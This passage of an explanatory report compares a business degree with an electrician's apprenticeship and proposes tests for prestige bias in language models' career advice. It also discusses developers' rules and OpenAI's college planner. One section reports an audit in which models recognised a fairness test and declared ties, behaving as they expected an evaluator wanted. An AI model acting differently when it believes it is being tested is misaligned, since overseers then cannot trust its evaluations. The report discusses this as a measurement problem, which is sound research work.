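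The 12.5% also applies only to people who graduate. In a reply to readers, Abel and Deitz say that allowing for dropouts would lower it by roughly 1.5 percentage points. It is also the middle of a wide range, and their analysis suggests that college may not pay off for at least a quarter of graduates. CBS News reports that this group out-earned the median high-school graduate by less than $10,000 in 2024 and got a return of 2.6%. Liberty Street Economics' *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025) adds that some students pay much more than average or need five or six years to finish.

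The second major advantage of a degree is flexibility. Business graduates work in management, finance, sales, computing and other fields, so someone who dislikes accounting can move without retraining. A bachelor's degree also gives access to graduate school, which the 12.5% figure excludes. Abel and Deitz argue that a degree opens professional careers in which pay keeps rising, and that people without one are more likely to work part-time or lose their jobs. The present-value formula also omits the value of keeping options open, which matters for an 18-year-old who doesn't yet know what they like.

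Older research supports the financial case for business in particular. The economist Douglas Webber, using data from the 2010s or earlier, estimated that attending college was worth between $95,000 and $275,000 in present value, depending on whether the student studied science and engineering, business, social sciences, or the arts and humanities. The gains were far less certain when college cost about $30,000 a year, especially for students of below-average ability.

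### The case for the apprenticeship

Advocates of the trades point to the years from 18 to 22. On the assumptions above, an apprentice earns about $164,000 in that time while the student spends $30,000, which leaves the graduate $194,000 behind. If both finish, the graduate's total earnings don't overtake the electrician's until about age 41. An electrician who saved some of the early pay could buy a house or start a business long before then.

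Low debt is the other main argument for the apprenticeship. Webber put the average debt of a then-recent class of graduates at $29,400, and students who leave without a degree may have debt but no better job to help them repay it. An apprentice has little reason to borrow, and the training leads to a licence that most states require, which limits competition from untrained workers. Electricians can later become master electricians, supervisors or project managers, or work for themselves.

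The trades also offer flexibility, though within a narrower range. Electricians work in homes, factories, offices and power generation, and nearly every town needs them. However, a licence from one state may not carry over to another, and a bad back that wouldn't stop an accountant from working could end an electrician's career.

Interest in the trades has grown in 2026. In July, AFP's *'Job forever'* (2026) reported that trade schools were "all the rage" because of AI, and quoted someone who recalled that the usual advice before the pandemic was "Go to college, get your four years." Growing interest doesn't necessarily mean that enrolment has risen or that the trades are a better choice. If many more people trained as electricians, competition could hold down their pay. The Bureau's projections can't show whether this will happen, because its method assumes that the supply of workers matches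 demand.

The early-pay argument is also weaker for older workers. On the pay scale above, an office worker who earns $60,000 and starts an apprenticeship at 35 would give up about $79,000 over five years and then earn about $3,000 a year more than before. They would be almost 65 before they recovered the money. Retraining could still make sense if their office job was likely to disappear or if they hated it, but the financial case for an 18-year-old doesn't apply to them.

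### Whether AI has already hurt new graduates

The calculation uses today's pay to estimate earnings over the next 47 years, which is hard to defend when AI is changing so fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its projections that technology will progress at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI systems could do or speed up. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found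 no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure.

The timing suggests that something other than AI started the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate unemployment risk in each group of occupations. The risk in exposed occupations, including business and finance, began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November, and then levelled off. The change closely followed the rise in interest rates, and once the researchers allowed for that, AI exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

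Insurance records miss new graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also analysed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released. But graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models affect found work faster after the release.

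Other researchers also doubt that AI is the main cause. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to previous summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They did find some link with jobs that people can do from home. New York Fed researchers suggest in The Daily Upside's *Don't blame AI for youth unemployment* that remote work discourages firms from hiring new staff because it makes them harder to train. The Economic Policy Institute blames low hiring across all industries in *Class of 2026*.

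These results weaken the claim that AI has already ruined the market for graduates, but they are less reassuring about the future. The unemployment records in the study by Frank and colleagues end in October 2025. The paper cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. A student who starts a degree now will look for work in about four years, and no study of past hiring can show what employers will want by then.

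Weak hiring of graduates also doesn't mean that people without degrees do better. Cline and Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed found that unemployment was consistently higher among young people with only a high-school diploma than among young graduates, as recounted in Conversable Economist's *Are the entry level jobs drying up for young adults* (2025). Few of those without degrees are qualified electricians, so the finding is weak evidence about the apprenticeship. But construction workers in general face a high and seasonal risk of unemployment. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk was typically 20–80% lower in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed, though this advantage had shrunk or disappeared in some recent quarters.

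### Robots and the safety of manual work

Manual work looks safe from AI mainly because most measures of exposure concern software. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) built a measure of exposure to robots. They listed 16 capabilities that robotics developers are working towards, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. They then had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, and weighted these ratings by how much each occupation relies on each ability.

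| Job family | Exposure to robotics | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Business and financial | −1.03 | 1.19 |

The numbers are standard deviations above or below the average occupation. Of 22 job families, construction and extraction is the most exposed to robotics and the least exposed to AI, while business is close to the reverse. The apprenticeship therefore carries less risk from AI than the business degree, but more from robotics.

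But the two risks aren't equally near. AI already does office tasks, whereas Sartor and colleagues' measure ignores whether robots can yet do the work, what they would cost and whether regulations would allow them. They describe it as an upper bound, not a forecast. Electricians also aren't among the 20 most exposed occupations, which include pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and lorry drivers. Much of an electrician's work is in old buildings, where the wiring is hard to reach and every job differs. Robots would probably take over repetitive wiring in new buildings first.

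The timing of a pay cut matters a great deal because later losses count for less in the calculation. If AI lowered business graduates' pay by 10% throughout their careers, the apprenticeship would lead by $93,000. If robots lowered electricians' pay by 20%, only from age 40, the degree would lead by $41,000. Nobody knows which is more likely.

AI may also raise demand for electricians for some time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects data centres and upgrades to the power grid to create work for them. That demand would weaken if companies cut their spending on AI, so some of the projected growth depends on the AI industry, which also threatens office jobs.

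The Bureau now publishes a ranking of occupations by AI exposure for use in career planning, but *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* says that high exposure doesn't mean a job will disappear and that low exposure doesn't make it safe. Three of the ranking's five sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. A model would be overconfident if it told the 18-year-old to become an electrician because the trade is "AI-proof", or to study business because employers will always need managers.

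### How confident an adviser could be

An adviser who knows nothing about the user can't confidently say which of these two paths is better financially. They could say with more confidence that either has an expected value roughly $170,000 higher than going straight to work without training, at a discount rate of 4%, and that dropping out of college is the most expensive mistake the user could make here. Evaluators could check a model's answer against these points, though a single recommendation of either path wouldn't show bias.

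The most important fact about the user is probably their chance of finishing. Good grades and a liking for study make the degree much more valuable, and an offer from a well-run apprenticeship programme does the same for the trade. Someone who struggled through high school and has no clear reason to study business has the worst odds with the degree, and a model shouldn't recommend it to them just because it is the usual next step.

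The next factor is the job the student hopes to get with the degree. Business graduates include both financial managers and customer service representatives, and a 10% difference in graduates' pay changes the result by about $82,000. A model should ask what the student wants to do with the degree before quoting an average. Local wages also matter, because pay in some places is far from the national median.

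Family money affects how much risk the student can take. Two students with the same grades could reasonably choose differently if one has parents who can pay for a failed year of college and the other would be left with debt. The adviser should explain that risk and ask about grants.

Finally, the student has to do the work for decades. Someone who hates sitting at a desk, or who is colour-blind and can't tell wires apart, should give that far more weight than $500 a year. The formula also leaves out the prestige of the two occupations and the stigma of vocational school, which matter here only if the student cares about them.

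## Tests that separate a forecast from a status judgment

Suppose a model suggests the business degree to the 18-year-old far more often than the electrician's apprenticeship. Its forecast might be correct, its estimate of what electricians earn might be wrong, or it might rank the degree higher whatever the figures are. Economists distinguish three similar causes when an employer offers two groups of workers different wages. In accurate statistical discrimination, the employer uses correct beliefs about how the groups differ on average to guess at what they can't see in an individual. Inaccurate statistical discrimination is the same kind of guess based on false beliefs. Taste-based discrimination comes from liking or disliking a group.

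A language model's career advice is a forecast when its beliefs about occupations are accurate and it gives no weight to prestige itself. Prestige bias can come from a preference for high-prestige occupations or from false beliefs that consistently make them look better than they are.

Unequal treatment can come from a preference or from a mistaken belief, and behaviour alone doesn't show which. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with an experiment in which 577 people, acting as employers, made wage offers to workers who had each answered 50 maths questions. The employers saw each worker's age, gender and nationality, but not the score. On average they offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. A researcher who assumed that the employers had accurate beliefs would conclude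 that they preferred Indian workers. But when asked, the employers expected the Americans to score 2.72 points lower than the Indians, a mistake large enough to explain the whole gap. After they saw the true averages, the extra pay for Indians fell by half.

Of 105 economics papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, only seven tested whether beliefs were wrong. The five tests below adapt their approach and others to career advice. No published study appears to have applied them to the choice between a trade and a degree.

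### Signed errors on pay and job growth

A researcher asks a model for the median pay of, say, 30 trades and 30 professions, and for the growth in each over the next ten years. Each question specifies the country and year and goes into a new chat without web search. The researcher then averages the signed errors of the answers separately for trades and professions.

A forecaster should be about equally wrong about trade pay and professional pay. If the model put trade pay 8% too low and professional pay 5% too high, its errors would line up with prestige. Checking for the same pattern within each group would also help, since a model that underestimates pay for welders more than for electricians is following the prestige ranking more closely than one that underestimates pay for all trades equally.

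Errors unrelated to prestige could distort the result. A model trained on old wage tables will underestimate most pay, which matters little here unless wages in one group have risen faster. When a model is uncertain, its estimates may also fall too close to the average, making them too high for low-paid jobs and too low for high-paid ones. Because professions tend to pay more, this would look like a bias in favour of the trades. Comparing trades and professions with similar pay avoids this problem. Growth forecasts are harder to score because the true figure doesn't exist yet. A forecast that differs from the official projection may be biased, or may reflect something the projection leaves out.

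*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest existing data. The researchers had four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, invent over 1.5 million workers in 41 American occupations, each with a salary. The models' median salaries ranked the occupations much as official figures do, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.80. But all four models exaggerated the pay of chief executives, from 132% too high for GPT-4 to 1,425% for Gemini. Prestige might explain this, but the models may well have described heads of huge companies, while most chief executives run small ones. The occupations include electricians, and the researchers released their raw data, so anyone could calculate the signed error for electricians' pay. That error would be based on the salaries of invented people, which aren't quite the same as estimates of typical pay.

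### Swapping the job title

A model that can correctly state what electricians earn can still leave that fact out of its advice. To test for this, a researcher gives the model two job titles, each with pay, hours, injury risk and entry cost, and asks which job would suit a particular user. The researcher then swaps the titles and nothing else, and asks again. If the model still chooses the job with the better terms, it is using the listed facts, but if its choice follows the title, something beyond those facts is affecting it.

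The titles need some care. An accountant has higher standing than a welder and also works in an office, so a preference for accountants could reflect either. Including two more titles separates them:

| American prestige score | Office work | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | Accountant (58.8) | Electrician (52.5) |
| Below 50 | Loan officer (43.8) | Welder (40.0) |

If both jobs offer equal terms, a model that favors prestige would choose the electrician over the loan officer, while one that favors office work would choose the loan officer. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* uses the same kind of crossed design to separate the effect of an institution's prestige from that of its country.

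The biggest problem with swapping job titles is that a new title also changes what the model assumes about everything the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products. When they raised a price, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that rival products cost more. As the price rose, the model's purchases first increased and then fell, whereas real people bought less. Similarly, a model may assume that an accountant earning $65,000 is a beginner with raises ahead and that a welder earning the same is near the top of the trade. Choosing the accountant would then be a sensible forecast.

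Stating more facts, such as pay after ten years, narrows the gap. But Gui and Toubia found that a model gives facts in the prompt more weight than people would in an ordinary decision. Their preferred solution was to explain the whole experiment to the model, which improved results for every model they tested.

Explaining a bias test to a model is risky because the model may then behave as it thinks it should. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank applicants who were identical except for their names. The models declared a tie every time. They did the same when applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and when asked what such requests were for, they usually said a fairness test. A model would probably also declare a tie between two jobs with identical terms, which would reveal nothing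 about its ordinary advice.

Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by giving the applicants different qualifications and rotating the names so that every group had each level of qualification equally often. A career test could rotate titles over jobs with different terms, and it should also rotate the order of the jobs. In the rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic effect did, and Chen and colleagues found that about 7.5% of models' choices in their Reddit dilemmas changed when the two options swapped places.

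If the swap shows no effect, the researcher needs to know whether the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in their data. Their analysis estimated a large disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. In a test of career advice, a researcher could switch five in every hundred answers from the trade to the office job and check whether the analysis detects the change.

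### Changing the user's goals

This test keeps the user's grades, savings and home town the same and changes only the goal. The 18-year-old wants a full wage soon and no debt in one version, to keep many careers open in the second, and to work with their hands in the third. A model that is forecasting should rank the apprenticeship higher when the user wants wages or manual work, and the degree higher when the user wants to keep options open. Prestige bias would show if the model ranked the degree first for every goal, or if it readily raised the degree when a goal favoured it but barely lowered it when a goal didn't.

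But a model can follow goals too closely. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models' investment advice depended mostly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely neglected their income, time horizon and need for cash. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites an estimate that models respond to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers do. A model that only echoed the user's goals would pass the career version of this test without forecasting anything. Some of the vignettes should therefore include a fact that ought to weaken the goal's influence on the advice, such as a bad back for a user who wants manual work, or a full scholarship for a user who fears debt.

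A model may also ignore a goal for reasons unrelated to status. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) measured how well Llama-3.1-8B's advice on invented dilemmas reflected the values real people had reported in a questionnaire. The correlation was 0.13 when the model had no information about the person. It rose to 0.29 when the prompt described all 19 of the person's values, and to 0.37 when it named only those that mattered most to the dilemma. So a wish to work outdoors might have little effect if it appears in a long self-description. The test should state the goal briefly and in the same place each time.

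### Counting costs and risks

An answer can present both paths and still steer the reader toward one through the drawbacks it mentions. To measure this, a researcher collects a few hundred answers comparing the apprenticeship with the degree, and has readers mark on a checklist which drawbacks each answer mentions. The researcher has to write the checklist before anyone reads the answers. For the degree, it would include fees, years without a wage, not finishing, and ending up in a job that doesn't need a degree. For the apprenticeship, it would include injury, wear on the body, leaving early, and periods without work.

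If the model is forecasting, the risks it mentions most should be those that are most likely and do the most damage. In the worked example above, leaving college after two years cost more than an electrician's injury at 45 and was much more likely. A model that mentioned injuries in 90 of 100 answers and dropping out of college in 20 would be steering the user away from the trade and toward college.

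One path may have more drawbacks than the other, so an answer need not list the same number for each. An answer with equal counts can also still favor one path. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) points out that a conversation can look balanced and still dwell on one side, for example on career opportunity over a relationship. An answer might spend a paragraph on back injuries in a trade and half a sentence on dropping out of college. Or it might follow every drawback of college with a remedy ("grants can help with that") and offer none for the drawbacks of the trade. Readers should therefore record how much space each risk gets and whether the answer offers a remedy for it.

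Having a model do the marking would save time but could reintroduce the bias. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o score the logic of advice from 1 to 5. It scored advice lower for users who prioritised personal values, such as achievement, than for users who prioritised social ones (3.68 and 3.86), even when the prompts differed only in the values they named. The researchers suspect that it was partly marking down the values themselves. People should check at least a sample of the marks.

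### New evidence in both directions

In this test, the model first estimates the probability that the apprenticeship would leave the 18-year-old better off financially. It then reads a report that electricians' pay has risen by 10% relative to graduates' pay or, in a separate chat, the same report with the two groups swapped. If the estimate is a forecast, the two reports should shift it by about the same amount in opposite directions. A model with prestige bias would lower its estimate after the report favoring graduates but barely raise it after the report favoring electricians.

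Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, ran a test of this kind on hospital data. The model Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that a patient in intensive care would need a ventilator. Strong signs of worsening raised its estimate by 45 points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. This gap arises partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, so the researchers divided each change by the room available. The model still reacted more to bad news than to good when the evidence was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was weak. Neutral information had no effect, which suggests the model wasn't simply reacting to any new text.

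Dividing each change by the available room can also mislead. Suppose a model gives the apprenticeship a 20% chance of being better, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a favorable report should double those odds while an unfavorable one should halve them. The favorable report should then raise the chance to 33% (1 to 2), and the unfavorable one should lower it to 11% (1 to 8). The increase covers 17% of the distance to 100%, but the decrease covers 44% of the distance to 0%, so a consistent forecaster would seem biased against the trade. Comparing the factor by which each report changes the odds avoids this problem, as does choosing a case where the model starts near 50%.

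The model's previous answer should not be in the chat. When Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and told the model that its earlier estimate had been 90% instead of 10%, its new estimate was 26 points higher.

Models can also overreact to disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that they gave opposing advice more weight than an ideal reasoner would. A model that initially favoured the degree might therefore respond strongly to good news about electricians, and look unbiased or even biased towards the trade. Test results need to include the model's initial preference, but that isn't enough by itself. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), a model's initial bias accounted for at most 17% of the variation in how unevenly it responded to pressure in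 opposite directions. So a model that recommends both paths equally often could still be much easier to push towards one of them.

New information also helps separate false beliefs from taste. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), discrimination based on beliefs shrinks as information about performance becomes more accurate, while taste-based discrimination need not. If a model stops favouring the degree once it has the correct figure for electricians' pay, its beliefs were probably the problem. If it repeats the figure and still recommends the degree, the cause is either taste or an unlisted feature of the job. However, a model may change its advice only because the user seems to want it to. Correct figures also don't always narrow a gap. The employers in the wage experiment had underestimated how far men outscored women, and after they learned the true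 averages, the pay gap in men's favour grew slightly.

### A regression with prestige added last

With recommendations for many occupations, a researcher can also estimate how much each known fact contributes. The recommendation rate is the share of answers to the 18-year-old's bare question that suggest a given occupation:

recommendation rate = constant + b₁ × pay + b₂ × growth + b₃ × entry cost + b₄ × risk + b₅ × prestige

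The researcher first fits the equation without prestige, then adds prestige and refits all the weights. Adding prestige last shows whether it explains anything that the other four variables can't.

Every number in the following example is invented, including the occupations.

| Invented occupation | Pay ($000) | Growth (%) | Entry cost ($000) | Injuries per 100 workers | Prestige | Rate from the first four facts (%) | Actual rate (%) |
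|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade A | 64 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 50 | 38 | 38 |
| Trade B | 60 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 31 | 27 |
| Office job C | 50 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 45 | 28 | 26 |
| Office job D | 70 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 60 | 34 | 38 |
| Profession E | 80 | 6 | 50 | 1 | 70 | 39 | 47 |
| Profession F | 90 | 3 | 100 | 1 | 75 | 31 | 41 |

The full equation for these six is:

rate = 5 + 0.5 × pay + 1 × growth − 0.2 × entry cost − 2 × injuries + 0.4 × (prestige − 50)

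For Profession F, the terms before prestige add up to 31, and prestige adds 0.4 × 25 = 10. Trade B and Profession F have the same rate based on the first four facts alone, but the model suggests the profession in 41 answers out of 100 and the trade in 27.

The leftover coefficient of 0.4 means that if two occupations match on pay, growth, cost and risk, but one scores 10 points higher on prestige, the model will suggest the more prestigious occupation 4 more times per 100 answers. A coefficient of zero would show no sign of prestige bias, and a negative one would mean the model favours less prestigious occupations.

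The 0.4 is unreliable, though. The equation has six numbers to estimate and only six occupations, so it was bound to fit perfectly. Without prestige, it still reproduces all six rates to within 0.3 points if the weight on pay rises from 0.5 to about 0.76, the weight on growth from 1 to 1.4, and the weight on injuries from −2 to −3.9. The same answers could therefore come from a language model that puts no weight on prestige and more on pay, growth and safety.

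This happens because prestige tends to rise with pay and fall with physical risk. If the other facts explained 70% of the variation in prestige, about as much as schooling and pay do in American ratings, the margin of error on the prestige coefficient would be 1.8 times as wide as if those facts were unrelated to prestige. Making up for that with more data would take more than three times as many occupations. It is more efficient to look for jobs in which prestige and pay diverge, such as well-paid trades that people rank low and badly paid professions that they rank high.

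Job qualities missing from the equation are a worse problem, because adding more occupations won't fix it. Work in high-prestige jobs is often cleaner, more comfortable and more independent. If every 10 points of prestige came with enough extra comfort to justify 4 more suggestions, the whole coefficient would reflect a reasonable preference for comfort. Conversely, if trades have an advantage the equation leaves out, such as an easier route to self-employment, a coefficient of zero might hide a bias against them. Adding measures of working conditions would help, but no list of a job's qualities is complete, so any remaining coefficient is best treated as a reason to run the title swap.

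Running the regression twice, first with official figures for pay and growth and then with the model's own estimates, can at least help separate errors in the model's estimates from a preference for prestige. If the prestige coefficient fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in the second version, most of the apparent bias would come from those errors, and better figures should improve the model's advice. If the coefficient stayed at 0.4, correcting the figures would do little to change the advice.

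### When standing matters to the user

Someone might object that prestige is a good reason to choose a job. People care whether their parents are proud of them and how strangers react to their jobs. If most users want some respect from their work, a model that counts prestige in a job's favour is giving them what they want.

If a user cares about occupational standing, recommending a high-standing occupation for that reason isn't prestige bias, because standing is then part of the job's fit with the user. But a model shouldn't assume that the user cares. People differ in how much they care, and the respect they want usually comes from particular people. National average prestige ratings are a poor guide to how an 18-year-old's family would see a job if they all work in construction. A user who reads that the degree is "the stronger choice" also can't tell that status was part of the reason,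 and so can't reject it. The model can ask, "Does it matter to you how other people see your job?" If it has to answer without asking, it can leave standing out of the ranking and mention it separately.

A researcher can easily test whether a model assumes that users want a respected job by comparing its advice to a user who wants one, a user who doesn't care, and a user who doesn't mention the matter. If the advice to the third user closely resembles the advice to the first, the model is probably making that assumption.

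Models may also give poor advice to users who do want status. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, advice was hardest to align with power, status, achievement and wealth, with every method they used. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. They suspect these values conflict with the caring, cautious manner developers train into models. Their study measured the values the advice expressed, not the occupations it recommended, so a model could avoid talking about status and still suggest law to everyone.

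### Bias in favour of the trades

The other objection is that these tests are designed to detect last decade's bias. Recent training text often claims that AI will replace office workers and that plumbing can't be automated. A model may have absorbed these claims as uncritically as an earlier model absorbed the advice to go to college, and it may oversell the trades as a result.

The story has some basis, but a model's confidence in it deserves little trust. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate how exposed the tasks in various occupations are to AI, and combined the ratings with surveys of British workers. The models agreed fairly well on which jobs are more exposed, but the share of jobs that scored above 0.5 on the exposure scale ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across models. An 18-year-old who asked two of these models whether office work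 is in danger could get opposite answers.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years on the same pairs of CVs and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between the 2023 and 2024 generations. A test designed only to catch the older bias would therefore have missed the bias in the newer models.

All five tests can detect a bias towards the trades if the researcher decides in advance to look for one. The model might overestimate electricians' pay or job growth, or choose whichever job has the trade's title. It might still rank the apprenticeship first for a user who wants to keep many careers open, warn about student debt but not about injuries, or disregard a report that electricians' pay has fallen. In the regression, a separate term for skilled trades would detect a preference that the prestige coefficient misses, since some trades rank above some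 office jobs in prestige.

Opposite biases can also cancel out. A model might underestimate electricians' pay because of the old story and overestimate their job security because of the new one, yet recommend the trade about as often as it should. The 18-year-old would get a reasonable suggestion for two wrong reasons, and it would stop being reasonable if one of the errors changed. Researchers should therefore publish the errors for pay and growth separately, both for each occupation and for the trades as a group.

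## Developers' rules, training data and the ChatGPT college planner

If a student with excellent grades tells a chat model that they want to become a plumber, the model could explain how to find an apprenticeship, or it could spend most of its answer on the universities that would accept them. Developers influence the answer through the rules they write for their models, the training data they use and the tools they build into the product. The published rules favour explaining how to find an apprenticeship, but they leave the model a lot of room to argue for university.

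### What the rules settle for the would-be plumber

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behaviour, puts the company's platform-level rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then the user's requests. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them without saying so. OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at that level to "avoid being paternalistic". For example, someone who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a student who says they want to be a plumber has lifted any default of surveying every option after school, so the model should answer if they ask how to find an apprenticeship.

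OpenAI also limits persuasion. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of that version, it wrote that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should work to understand their goals. The trade press, including Maginative in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, took this to cover steering by selective emphasis or omission. A model that agreed to help the student, then dwelt on burst pipes and bad knees, would break that rule even if every sentence were true. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since February 2025, but still lists respect for "user freedom" among the document's purposes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*.

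Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude leads to much the same answer. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that its nudges could have an outsized effect on society. That concern applies strongly to career advice, because a popular model that favours universities could influence millions of people, compared with the few hundred students a year influenced by a school counsellor with the same preference.

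Neither document settles whether the model should bring up university unasked. OpenAI wants models to give "critical feedback when appropriate", and Anthropic's concern for long-term wellbeing could also justify such feedback. Good grades are relevant because they make finishing a degree more likely. But in the worked example, the degree was worth less than 4% more than the apprenticeship to someone certain to finish whichever they chose. A model could reasonably mention that difference in a sentence, or decide that it was too small to raise with someone who has already chosen. The companies don't specify how large a difference has to be before the model should mention it.

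The ban on steering doesn't help much here, because leaving university out could count as an omission and mentioning it could count as pushing an agenda. It's more useful to reverse the case and see whether the model suggests plumbing to a strong student who wants to study law. A model that mentions law school to every would-be plumber but never mentions a trade to a would-be lawyer is treating only the choice of plumbing as a possible mistake. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the developer should be able to say which fact about pay, risk or the student explains it.

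The wording of the request also matters. A student who asks "How do I start?" has already decided, so the rules nearly settle the answer. "Should I become a plumber?" invites a comparison with other paths. A student who asks "Would plumbing be a waste of my grades?" is asking almost directly about status, and a model could easily adopt the usual view of what good grades are for.

The rules also can't correct errors in what a model has learned. A model with no agenda could still talk the student out of the trade by understating plumbers' pay. OpenAI's basic standards include factual accuracy, but requiring accuracy doesn't give the model the correct figure.

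A 16-year-old would come under additional rules. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically moves users to a teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI also has an Under-18 Model Spec. Weldon, in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, quotes four commitments behind the product, including "encourage real-world support" and "treat teens like teens". Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told AP (2026) that treating teens like teens means not talking down to them, which presumably includes taking a plan to become a plumber seriously.

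However, encouraging real-world support could steer the student away from the trades, because it would probably mean sending them to parents and school counsellors. Few parents in Jobber's survey preferred a trade for their own child. Suggesting that the student talk to a working plumber would meet the same commitment and might teach them more.

### The college planner

OpenAI announced a College Planner for ChatGPT for Teens in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, dated 7 October 2026. The tool researches colleges, gathers their requirements and deadlines, and shows a student which steps remain (Jornal 24 Horas, *ChatGPT ganha ferramenta para ajudar adolescentes a escolher a faculdade*, 2026). It also tracks financial aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers (Revell, *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI designed the first version for American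 high-school students and plans to offer it in other countries.

The announcement has no section on a similar tool for apprenticeships. Apart from the planner, its sections cover work with Boston Children's Hospital, flashcards and quizzes, and how teenagers use ChatGPT. The account in Jornal 24 Horas doesn't mention vocational courses. The planner may still be useful to some future tradespeople, since many American community colleges teach plumbing or welding. Students can also ask about apprenticeships in an ordinary chat, though they would have to keep track of the deadlines themselves.

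OpenAI has supported vocational education elsewhere. AVID Open Access' *OpenAI's Teen AI Literacy Blueprint* summarises a plan in which the company calls for more maths, science and career technical education, the American term for vocational classes. But OpenAI wants these classes to prepare students for AI and other new technology, which is a weak argument for teaching trades such as plumbing.

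The best argument for the planner is that many students have hardly anyone else to ask. *AI Education and Employment Copilot*, published by Making Waves, an education organisation that built its own advice tool, cites 464 students per counsellor in California. A counsellor who spent six hours a day for 180 days only meeting students one at a time could give each of them about two hours and 20 minutes a year. Well-off families can pay for private advice. According to Jornal 24 Horas, OpenAI wants to make this kind of help available whatever a family's finances, alongside counsellors and parents.

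Poorer students also lose the most when they miss an aid deadline or don't claim a fee waiver. In the school counselling audit, models recommended less ambitious paths for low-income students when given little other information about them. A planner that shows every student the same steps could offset some of that difference.

The planner is probably helpful for students who have already chosen college, but more of a problem for those who are undecided. It gives them a list of tasks and a record of progress for college, while the other path requires them to find local programmes and work out the entry rules alone. Some will choose college because it is easier to start. The planner could therefore lead more students to choose college even if ChatGPT's advice in chat were balanced.

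This wouldn't necessarily be prestige bias. College applications are complicated, and a company could build a planner simply because many teenagers need one. ACT, which runs a college entrance exam, also has an AI Advisor that builds a list of colleges and estimates the student's chances of admission, although it covers careers too.

Whether the tilt does harm depends on which students it brings in. The planner could do a lot of good if it gets capable students to apply who otherwise wouldn't, and helps them pay for college, but if it draws in students with little interest in studying, it could leave them with debt and no degree, the costliest outcome in the worked example. To find out, OpenAI would have to follow students who were undecided when they first opened the planner and see how many enrolled and how many finished.

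An apprenticeship planner would need many of the same functions, since apprenticeships also have deadlines, entry requirements and interviews. Adding one would answer most of the objection without taking anything away from students who want to go to college.

### What more balanced data achieved

Developers can also change a model's training examples. In *OccuQuest*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied instruction data, the sample requests and answers used to teach a model how to respond to users. They took 10,000 examples from each of three well-known collections and had ChatGPT sort them by occupational category. In two collections, over 15% were about IT and software development, while less than 0.8% were about "facilities", a category that includes groundskeepers.

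The researchers think this happens because people close to the AI industry produce most of the examples. A welder, for instance, is much less likely to contribute. The third collection, Dolly, came from more than 5,000 employees of Databricks, a software company.

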